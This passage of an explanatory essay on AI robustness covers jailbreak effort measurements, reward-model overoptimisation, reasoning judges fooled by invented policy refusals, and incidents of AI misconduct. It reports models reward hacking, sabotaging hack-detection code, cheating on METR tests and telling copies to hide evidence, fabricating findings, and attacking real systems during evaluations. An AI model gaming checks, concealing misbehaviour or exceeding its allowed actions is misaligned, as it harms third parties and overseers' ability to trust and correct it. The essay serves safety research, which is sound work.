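| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Longer reasoning made the testers' job about twice as hard, but 23 attempts is not a serious obstacle for a determined attacker. Levels 2, 3 and 4 also differed little.

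The results were much less encouraging when the rules were open to interpretation. An attacker could rephrase a request until answering it no longer clearly broke the policy, and longer reasoning didn't help with that. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge. More time may help a judge apply a clear law correctly, but it can't supply the details a vague law leaves out. They also found that an attacker could sometimes get a model to reason less, although a monitor could watch for unusually short reasoning.

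In a later paper, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that extra reasoning also made smaller models that anyone can download more robust, but only when the reasoning was hidden from attackers. When attackers could see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, perhaps because each extra step gave attackers more to exploit.

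*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning protects a model most when the attacked input resembles its training data, so adversarially trained models benefit more than unprotected ones. If that is right, extra reasoning can supplement adversarial training but can't replace it.

Reasoning also did little in some practical tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and longer reasoning gave o3-mini a negligible benefit. In Go, extra search at first defeated the passing attack but not the ring attack, because KataGo's search relied on the same mistaken judgement of rings.

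### Must a robust system be less accurate?

Greater capability could make exploitation worse if the most accurate system were always easier to attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which this trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable.

A classifier must predict whether an example's label *y* is +1 or −1. Its inputs are one strong feature, which equals the correct label 95% of the time, and *d* weak features. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with average *η* · *y* and standard deviation 1, where *η* is very small. With 10,000 weak features and *η* = 0.03, the sign of any one of them matches the label about 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so it is centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the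 label about 99.9% of the time. To achieve high ordinary accuracy, the classifier should rely on the weak features and mostly ignore the strong one.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2*η*, or 0.06. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change that small can't flip its sign. But it can shift every weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the weak features together then indicate the wrong label 99.9% of the time.

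No classifier can avoid the problem by combining the features more cleverly. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on ordinary examples, and in 5% of those examples the strong feature is wrong and disagrees with the usual pattern of the weak ones. The classifier is wrong whenever it follows the strong feature in these conflicts. Since it is wrong on only 1% of all ordinary examples, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts.

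Under attack, the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and the attacker makes the weak ones disagree with it. To the classifier, these examples look exactly like the earlier conflicts. It can therefore trust the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, which gives an accuracy of at most 95% × 20% = 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p* and the classifier's ordinary accuracy is 1 − *δ*, then

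accuracy under attack ≤ *p* · *δ* / (1 − *p*)

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the results in the last row. More training data wouldn't help, because the features themselves set the limit.

The proof is sound, but real data may not have this structure. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a task for which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. If a photograph of a cat shows several strong signs of a cat, such as ears, whiskers and a tail, a classifier could be accurate without using any weak features. Human performance is some evidence that such classifiers are possible for many tasks, but machines beat people on some image tests, perhaps by using weak features that people ignore.

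*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that, under a stricter definition, the altered examples in this kind of model aren't proper adversarial inputs. The objection is worth taking seriously because anyone who knew exactly how the data arose, and saw only the altered example, would nearly always choose the other label. It is then unclear whether the classifier has made a mistake or the attacker has changed the right answer, as in the CIFAR-10 pictures that no longer showed the original object.

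Experiments haven't found that robustness lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by a fixed amount. The CIFAR-10 network that performed best under attack got 93.7% of ordinary pictures right, about six points below the best ordinary classifiers, which got nearly all of them right. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy when data was plentiful but could raise it when data was scarce. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, adversarial training usually didn't lower ordinary accuracy.

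Robust systems could keep improving even if robustness always lowered performance by six points. Developers who accepted that loss could still build a better system than an undefended one from a few years earlier, though it would lag behind the best undefended system of its own time.

### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

Developers of the leading chatbots train them to refuse dangerous requests, and some add separate programs that look for harmful exchanges. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests these safeguards and looks for universal jailbreaks, which get past them for a wide range of harmful requests.

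According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of attackers, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours. That is a far larger increase than any of the scaling studies would suggest for six months of progress. But the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the 40-fold figure covers only two models and one kind of request.

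Davies said that defeating one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to compromise than those available only through a company's service. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance, and Davies attributed the improvement to developers' effort and investment.

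Results from 2026 also show that protection is strong in some places and weak in others. In May, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This figure can't show whether progress has slowed since the seven-hour result, because the model and the kind of request were different.

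*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of effort on each. FAR.AI deliberately set a modest standard, using combinations of publicly documented attacks, so a model that passed might still fail against experts who study it closely. The results show that developers can already block many known attacks, and that some leading companies hadn't done so. Someone refused by one chatbot can try another, so the least secure of several equally capable models may matter more than their average security.

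### Cryptography or software security?

Security has improved before in fields where attackers once won easily. In cryptography, defenders eventually pulled far ahead. People broke one another's ciphers for centuries, including during the Second World War. The United States published a standard cipher called DES in 1975, and by 1999 an attacker with enough computers could find a DES key in about a day by trying every possible key. Its successor, AES, became the standard in 2001, and there is no publicly known practical way to break the cipher itself.

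The slopes explain much of this success. A cipher's key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. Adding a bit barely increases the computation needed for encryption, but it doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try. DES used 56 bits and AES uses at least 128, so trying every AES key would take at least 2⁷² (nearly five billion trillion) times as many attempts as trying every DES key. But in the spam experiment, when the defender doubled the compute used for training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute as before.

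No comparable defence exists for AI systems. A cipher does one precisely defined job, and everyone can agree on whether someone has broken it. A chatbot has to handle almost any request, and even expert judges sometimes disagree about whether an answer breaks the rules. In OpenAI's reasoning experiments, attacks often stopped working when the task had an exact answer but kept working when the policy was vague. Developers may therefore make narrow, well-specified components very hard to exploit long before they can do the same for a general assistant.

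Software security is a closer comparison. Major operating systems almost certainly still contain flaws that would let an attacker take control remotely, but most attackers can no longer find one. Software companies achieved this by fixing flaws, adding layers of protection and limiting what each program may do, though attacks never stopped. By that standard, raising the time experts need to get past a chatbot's safeguards from minutes to hours is real progress, even if they still succeed every time.

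But this kind of progress can reverse when attackers get better tools. The AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and expected that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that the network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so a real company might be harder to break into.

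That test measured attacks on ordinary software, not on AI systems, but attackers could also use capable models to search for blind spots in other models. Developers can run the same searches first and fix what they find, though the fixes don't reach copies people have already downloaded.

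## What goes wrong when the AI systems that train and check other AI can be exploited?

When an AI system that trains or checks another has blind spots, the second system can score well by exploiting them instead of doing good work. In experiments, the true quality of a model's answers often rises at first and then falls while its score keeps rising. Fresh human feedback can correct the problem if people notice it, but researchers disagree about how much feedback highly capable systems would need.

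### Why training finds a helper's blind spots

Most plans for making advanced AI safe rely on helpers, which are other AI systems that train or check the main one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that many of these plans will fail if the main system can exploit its helper. Developers use helpers because human judgement is slow, and a chatbot in training may produce far more answers than people could read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare only a sample of the answers, and a reward model learns from their choices and scores the rest.

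Suppose people usually prefer the longer of two answers because it contains more information. The reward model may then learn to reward length itself. When the main system happens to repeat itself, its answer gets longer and scores higher, so training makes repetition more likely. After thousands of such adjustments, the main system may produce pages of padding without ever representing the reward model as something to fool.

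Even a crude AI system might be able to exploit the more sophisticated AI that trains or checks it, because many methods for finding adversarial inputs are much simpler than the networks they work against.

The FAR.AI essay subjectively rates five ways of using helpers. In these ratings, "incentive" includes pressure from training as well as any goals the main system might have.

| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Main system's incentive | Overall risk |
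|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system's ability to exploit its helper depends on how much computing power it can use for an attack and how much it can learn about the helper. Attacks are easier if the system can query the helper freely than if it knows only roughly what kind of test to expect, and easier still if it can read the helper's code and internal settings.

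Reward models are the worst case because the whole aim of training is to raise their score. Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone, has the same problem. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge's verdict on which made the better case becomes the training score. Debate may protect a person from being misled by one system, but it can't protect them from an argument that also fools the AI meant to expose its flaw.

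In imitation learning, the main system learns to reproduce examples of what people did. It gains nothing by producing output that looks better than the examples, so training puts little pressure on it to deceive anyone. The nearest equivalent to reward hacking is copying the examples too closely, which is fairly harmless. But the system ends up only roughly as good as the people it copies.

Iterated distillation and amplification tries to get past that limit. Developers start with a model that imitates people and let it break a hard question into parts, which it passes to copies of itself. They then train a new model to imitate the combined result, and repeat. A copy that is trying to get a useful answer has little incentive to ask a question that will trip up another copy. But the copies are highly able to exploit each other because they all have the same weaknesses, and one bad answer to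 a sub-question could spread to the final result.

Auditing finished models can help select one that passes the audit, even if nobody uses the result as a training score. A company that has spent a fortune on a model is unlikely to discard it after one failed audit, and will probably adjust the training and try again. If every version is dangerous and has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%.

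### How true quality falls while the score rises

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when answers are optimized too heavily for a reward model's score. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. The researchers treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then either selected answers that scored well with the smaller models or trained a model to produce them.

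The simplest way to do this is best-of-*n* sampling. A model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moves the answers from the model's usual ones, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For best-of-*n*, with natural logarithms,

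KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

They defined the distance *d* as the square root of this divergence, and found that the true reward followed a simple curve:

true reward = *d* · (*α* − *β* · *d*)

The starting model's average reward counts as zero. *α* sets how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and *β* sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels the improvement. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, for example, it peaks at *d* = 2 and returns to zero at *d* = 4:

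| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| about 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, picking the answer that the reward model scores highest out of 16 gives 90% of the possible benefit. But the highest-scoring answer out of 24 million is no better on average than one picked at random, because selecting from that many mostly finds answers that the reward model overrates.

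Gao and colleagues chose the curve using results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000, so it wasn't just a formula fitted after the fact. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself instead of choosing among its answers, followed a slightly different curve:

true reward = *d* · (*α* − *β* · log *d*)

Reinforcement learning covers much more distance than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so the distances in the two formulas aren't comparable. Both curves eventually turn down.

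Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise varies as much as the quality. An answer that scores two points above average will then be one point better than average, on average. The score overstates the gain, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model's preference for longer answers may work well at ordinary lengths but badly for extremely long answers.

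Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so they held up better as optimization increased. More training comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The fall didn't start noticeably sooner with a larger main model, but the researchers tried only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Developers commonly subtract points from the score as the main model moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, this penalty worked much like stopping training early, and it didn't improve the true reward at any given distance from the starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings. They also doubt that their curves would hold for a system able to manipulate its reward model deliberately, which their models were too weak to do.

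### Judges that reason, and answers that fool them

Developers now often use a language model as the judge. Letting the judge reason about an answer before scoring it might make the judge harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with a design like Gao and colleagues'. They treated scores from the open model gpt-oss-120b as correct, trained smaller judges to give the same scores, from 0 to 9, and then used those judges to train other models.

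Models trained with judges that scored answers without reasoning followed the familiar pattern, with rising scores from their own judges and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. Models trained with reasoning judges got very high scores from both their own judges and gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that these scores were misleading.

One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse requests by claiming that they broke a usage policy, which it invented to match the request. It then added an assessment of its own answer that declared the refusal appropriate. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a public test called Arena-Hard. In the creative writing part of that test, the model won about 90% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. It did so even though the researchers had added rules to the judges'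 instructions to discourage answers that merely aimed for high scores.

Ordinary tests of the judges did little to predict their effects when used to train other models. Once trained, judges with and without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a fairly similar degree on a fixed set of answers, but the models trained with them turned out very differently. A fixed set measures only a judge's average-case performance on answers that were not optimised to score well with it.

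In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward exposed the exploitation, but here the exploit fooled the model that stood in for the truth. This may have happened because reasoning judges imitated gpt-oss-120b closely enough to share its blind spots. If so, more scores from the same model would have reinforced the trick. A person who had asked for a short story would have spotted it immediately.

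### Would fresh human feedback fix the problem?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks exploitable AI systems that train and check other AI are much less dangerous than the FAR.AI essay suggests. He and Adam Gleave discussed this at length in 2023.

Greenblatt mainly argued that developers don't have to train against the same reward model forever. Suppose the main system learns to get high scores from the reward model with confident nonsense. Human raters will see some of the nonsense and mark it down. Developers then retrain the reward model on the new ratings, and the trick stops working. The main system may find another trick, but retraining on the next batch of ratings will correct that one too.

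On this view, the reward model only has to be roughly right about the answers the main system is currently likely to give, and only until the next batch of human ratings arrives. A less robust reward model just makes training less sample-efficient, so developers need more ratings to get the same result. Greenblatt believed that sample efficiency was already good enough in practice and was improving as models grew, and that companies had strong commercial reasons to improve it further. He thought the same reasoning applied to debate and similar methods. The process does need human raters who aren't fooled, but he considered that a separate problem.

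Gleave accepted much of this. He later agreed that in ordinary RLHF with regular human feedback, the lack of robustness is a problem of sample efficiency. He thought that, at worst, the system would keep moving from one trick to the next during training and end up useless but probably not very dangerous.

Gleave still thought the number of extra corrections could be enormous, depending on how much the reward model learns from each one. Suppose its mistakes involve ten features of an answer, each either present or absent. If it learns about each feature separately, ten corrections might be enough. If it has to see every combination, it needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With 30 features, the figures are 30 and more than a billion. If the number of corrections grows exponentially, he argued, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people rate the main system directly.

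He also pointed to adversarial training, which is essentially a deliberate version of the same process. With practical amounts of computing power, it had made models more robust but still vulnerable, and he saw no reason why RLHF should do better by accident. KataGo is an example of the case where the process takes a lot of computing power, because it had to learn each variation of the ring attack more or less separately.

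Greenblatt replied that RLHF was commercially popular and working well, so anyone who expected the trend to reverse should say why. Gleave objected that the same reasoning would suggest there was no need to worry about AI safety, since models trained with RLHF were also becoming more helpful and less toxic. Greenblatt answered that it is reasonable to extrapolate a trend unless there is a specific reason not to. He thought there was such a reason for AI takeover, but he hadn't seen one for sample efficiency.

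Gleave offered a possible reason. A language model has already absorbed many abilities from human writing, and RLHF may mostly teach it which ones to use. That doesn't take many ratings, but teaching it to do something better than any person would take far more training. Collecting new human ratings throughout that training would be too expensive, so developers would rely more on the reward model, and the main system would exploit it. Another participant questioned the premise, because a model may have to become smarter than people to predict their writing really well, and then bringing out abilities it already has could be enough to make it superhuman.

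Gleave also thought RLHF's success might be misleading because people mostly hear about the tasks on which it works. If it works badly on a valuable task, developers will still want a system that does the task and may settle for a less reliable score.

His strongest objection was about work that people can't judge. Human feedback corrects an exploit only if somebody recognises it as one. A rater can tell that a refusal isn't a short story, but may not notice a disguised flaw in a 5,000-page technical design. Gao and colleagues mention a simpler failure, in which a robotic hand trained with human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

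Gleave thought the best reply to this was that scalable oversight already has to cope with people who say "I don't know" about much of the work. A helper could learn to give the same answer when it gets a suspicious input, and the wider oversight process could then investigate. Detecting an adversarial input may be easier than judging it correctly, but researchers hadn't solved detection either.

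### What later experiments suggest about the cost

Greenblatt had also mentioned direct preference optimisation, then a new method, which trains the main system on human comparisons without a separate reward model. He thought this should remove the concern about reward models. Gleave suspected that it only hid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports Gleave, finding that models trained with methods of this type over-optimise too. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted the new results, with about half the error of a simpler curve. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers, so some of the measured change could reflect its blind spots.

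Getting rid of the separate reward model therefore doesn't solve the problem, but this leaves Greenblatt's main argument about fresh ratings untouched. Gao and colleagues had worked out what their formula would imply for repeated feedback. If developers collect new ratings and train a new reward model *k* times, and each round covers an equal part of the total distance *d*, then

true reward = *d* · (*α* − *β* · log *d* + *β* · log *k*)

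This is exactly *k* times the gain from a single round over a distance of *d*/*k*. Ten rounds could therefore achieve ten times the best result of one round, as one might hope from Greenblatt's argument. But the calculation assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a language model with 410 million parameters over four rounds of feedback, using a much larger reward model to simulate the human raters. In each round, they collected new comparisons of the current model's answers. The reward models became more robust with each round, and the true quality of the answers improved. Keeping the comparisons from earlier rounds, instead of training each reward model only on the latest ones, helped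 a great deal.

For most versions of the method, though, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four whatever the researchers tried. These results are far from both ten rounds giving ten times the benefit and exponential growth in the effort required, but four rounds with very small models can't show what would happen in a long training run with an advanced one.

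A theoretical result from September 2026 gives Gleave's worry about exponential cost some support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a main system can improve using a fixed set of *M* human comparisons. In their simplified model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. They prove that

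improvement ≤ *σ* · √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

*K* is the largest KL divergence from the starting model that the developers allow, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The term with *M* appears because *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers. The developers learn nothing about the rest, so they can do no better than choose the best answer they know about. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

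If every answer is relevant to every prompt (*p* = 1) and *K* isn't the limiting factor, 1,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. Doubling the 3.9 limit would take about eight trillion comparisons.

Real reward models learn general patterns, so this limit might not apply to them. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest true quality each could achieve before over-optimisation set in. The results closely followed the square root of the logarithm of *M*, while a curve proportional to *M* fitted badly. For the smallest reward models, the data were not enough to distinguish the square root of the logarithm from the logarithm itself, but both grow very slowly.

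This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the developers in this model collect all their comparisons in advance. Greenblatt's argument depends on choosing new comparisons after seeing what the main system has learned to do, and Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future research. The limit would also apply to a reward model that nobody could exploit, because the limit comes from having too little information. I think the result makes exponential cost more plausible for training on a fixed set of ratings, but provides little evidence about whether regular feedback avoids that cost.

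### Does learning to exploit a score change anything else?

Gleave told Greenblatt he was most concerned that exploiting a reward model would do harm beyond wasting data, though he also found it plausible that sample efficiency would get worse or wouldn't improve enough. If training rewards bad behaviour for a while, it may develop a part of the system that works against people's interests. Later corrections might remove that part, or they might teach it to hide from the training process.

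Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect this. He thought that learning an occasional trick would have little effect on a model's general behaviour, and that the failures would be harmless and mainly reduce productivity. He also expected them to appear early, because a model doesn't need to be clever to exploit a reward model, and he thought companies would have a strong incentive to fix them.

Anthropic tested a version of Gleave's worry in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. The company first taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early with a signal that makes the tests register as passed. It then trained the model on real exercises from its own training where such cheating was possible, and the model learned to cheat.

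The model's behaviour on unrelated tasks also got worse. It became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks as an agent.

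This counts against the expectation that exploiting a score only wastes data. But the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and picked exercises where cheating was possible, so the 12% figure isn't an estimate of how often ordinary models would do this. The model also exploited programming tests, not a reward model trained on human preferences.

One remedy was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, so the harm seems to depend on how the model interprets what it is doing. This result partly supports Greenblatt's view that developers can find and fix such problems as they arise, though they have to look in the right places. In this experiment, a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

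Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggest that early exploitation can also be hard to undo. When each round of training continued from the previous round's model, the model often failed to recover from over-optimisation in early rounds. Restarting from the original model each round was more reliable, but limited how much the model could improve.

### When cheating makes a test unreadable

Exploitation can also ruin a test that plays no part in training. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

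The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate what Sol could have done honestly, while counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Excluding attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR instead used other test results supplied by OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol probably wasn't far ahead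 of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

The FAR.AI essay rated the risk for auditing tools as low to medium, partly because the main system can't practise on them directly. Sol's behaviour suggests that a model that generally looks for shortcuts to a high score may not need to practise on a particular test to exploit it. METR notes that the wording of the instructions and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

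METR also found some reassurance in the episode. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and OpenAI shared incidents from its own use of the model. OpenAI had also avoided training directly on the model's private reasoning, which would have pushed the model to hide its intentions there. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would probably notice more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

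A future model that is caught cheating much less often could therefore be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection instead of to stop cheating. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says outside evaluators can't tell whether a model has stopped cheating or learned to hide it just by testing it before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

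## How dangerous is a well-intentioned AI system that others can exploit?

Suppose developers get past the problems of training and checking, and build a main system with good aims. It can still do harm if someone misleads it about what it is doing, if many copies of it make the same mistake at once, or if its skill far exceeds its judgement. Such failures did real but limited damage in 2025 and 2026. How much worse they could get depends mostly on how much these systems control and whether people can undo the damage.

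### How a false picture defeats good aims

A system's actions depend on its aims and on what it believes about the situation. An attacker who can't change the aims can try to deceive the system about the situation. For example, testing a company's defences is helpful if the company asked for the test and a crime if it didn't, so an attacker might falsely claim that it did.

Suppose a system estimates a probability *q* that a request for such a test is genuine. Helping does good worth *b* if the request is genuine, and harm worth *h* if it isn't. A system that simply aims for the best expected result will help when *q* · *b* is greater than (1 − *q*) · *h*, which is the same as

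*q* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

If helping a dishonest customer would do nine times as much harm as helping an honest one would do good, a well-intentioned system helps once it is more than 90% sure the customer is honest. An attacker can exploit the system by pushing that estimate past 90%, without making it indifferent to harm. Developers can set a stricter threshold, but then the system turns away more honest customers, a form of robustness tax.

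A system can fall for a false request without having a blind spot. If 999 requests in 1,000 are genuine and the false one looks exactly like the rest, a system with perfect judgement would be 99.9% sure that the false one was genuine, and would help the attacker. A system has a blind spot if it gives too little weight to evidence that would have stopped a sensible person. Better judgement would fix a blind spot, but only an outside check, such as proof that the company ordered the test, protects against a perfect imitation.

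### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a deception of this sort. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences, and gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

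The case shows that a false story can get past extensive training to avoid harm, and that a capable model can then do most of a hacking team's work. It is weaker evidence of brittleness, because the operators hid the wider purpose from the instances of Claude that did the work. A person who worked on all 30 targets would presumably have wondered who the client was, but a human contractor who saw only one small task at a time might have fallen for the story too. One campaign that got through also doesn't show how often Claude rejects such stories.

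Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic eventually detected them because of their sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned their accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. Anthropic could observe only its own models, but it thinks other leading models probably behave similarly.

### The Golem problem and the 2026 breaches

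A system can also misjudge its situation when nobody is trying to deceive it. Morris and colleagues use the term "Golem Problem" for a system that is superhuman in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to operate safely. (The golem of Jewish legend is a powerful clay figure that carries out orders literally.) Such a system might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. Its skill makes the misjudgement dangerous, because a less skilled system would fail before doing much damage.

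Something close to this happened when Claude models broke into real organisations during safety tests. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It was the second major AI company that month, after OpenAI, to report that its models had hacked real targets (Nolan, 2026).

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. Because of a mistake in the set-up, it did have access, and it attacked real systems. The models ran without the extra safeguards that come with released versions. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had happened in January:

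| Model | Damage | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Four runs attacked one company, downloading user data and deleting records | Recognised that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its environment as simulated |
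| Internal research model | Broke into the systems of an unrelated organisation | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Only preliminary findings |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. It argued that Claude had attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of the simulation. If so, the breaches are an almost pure example of good aims combined with a false belief about the situation.

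Anthropic judged the models less favourably in its September assessment. It found that their reasoning was biased, because they tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and that they were reckless, because they kept trying to complete the task even when that could do harm.

Mythos 5 provided the clearest evidence. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. When researchers restarted the run from several points with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate instances of Mythos 5 that saw outputs from the incident one at a time, without the earlier context,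 were much more likely to identify a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly but mostly failed to do so during the task.

The breaches are good evidence of brittleness, because one false statement in the models' instructions contributed to serious misjudgements that lasted for hours, even though nobody was trying to mislead them. They are weaker evidence about well-intentioned systems, because a reckless system's aims aren't entirely good. They also can't show how often a released model would behave this way in ordinary use, where it would have safeguards and usually wouldn't be told to attack anything.

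The false statement can't explain every incident, either. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that flawed training exercises contributed to the July incidents. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its task, while the company's released models misbehaved less. Reward hacking during training may therefore be one source of the recklessness.

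### When copies share a blind spot

A company's 1,000 employees will make somewhat different judgements, but 1,000 copies of one model may all make the same one. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of failing badly on any given day. If the copies fail independently, about one fails per day on average, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in nine million. If they all have the same weakness and meet the same conditions, all 1,000 fail together on about one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days.

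Both cases average one failure per day, but a hospital or a bank can cope with one failure a day much more easily than with 1,000 at once. An opponent who knows about the weakness can also choose the day on which the 1,000 failures happen.

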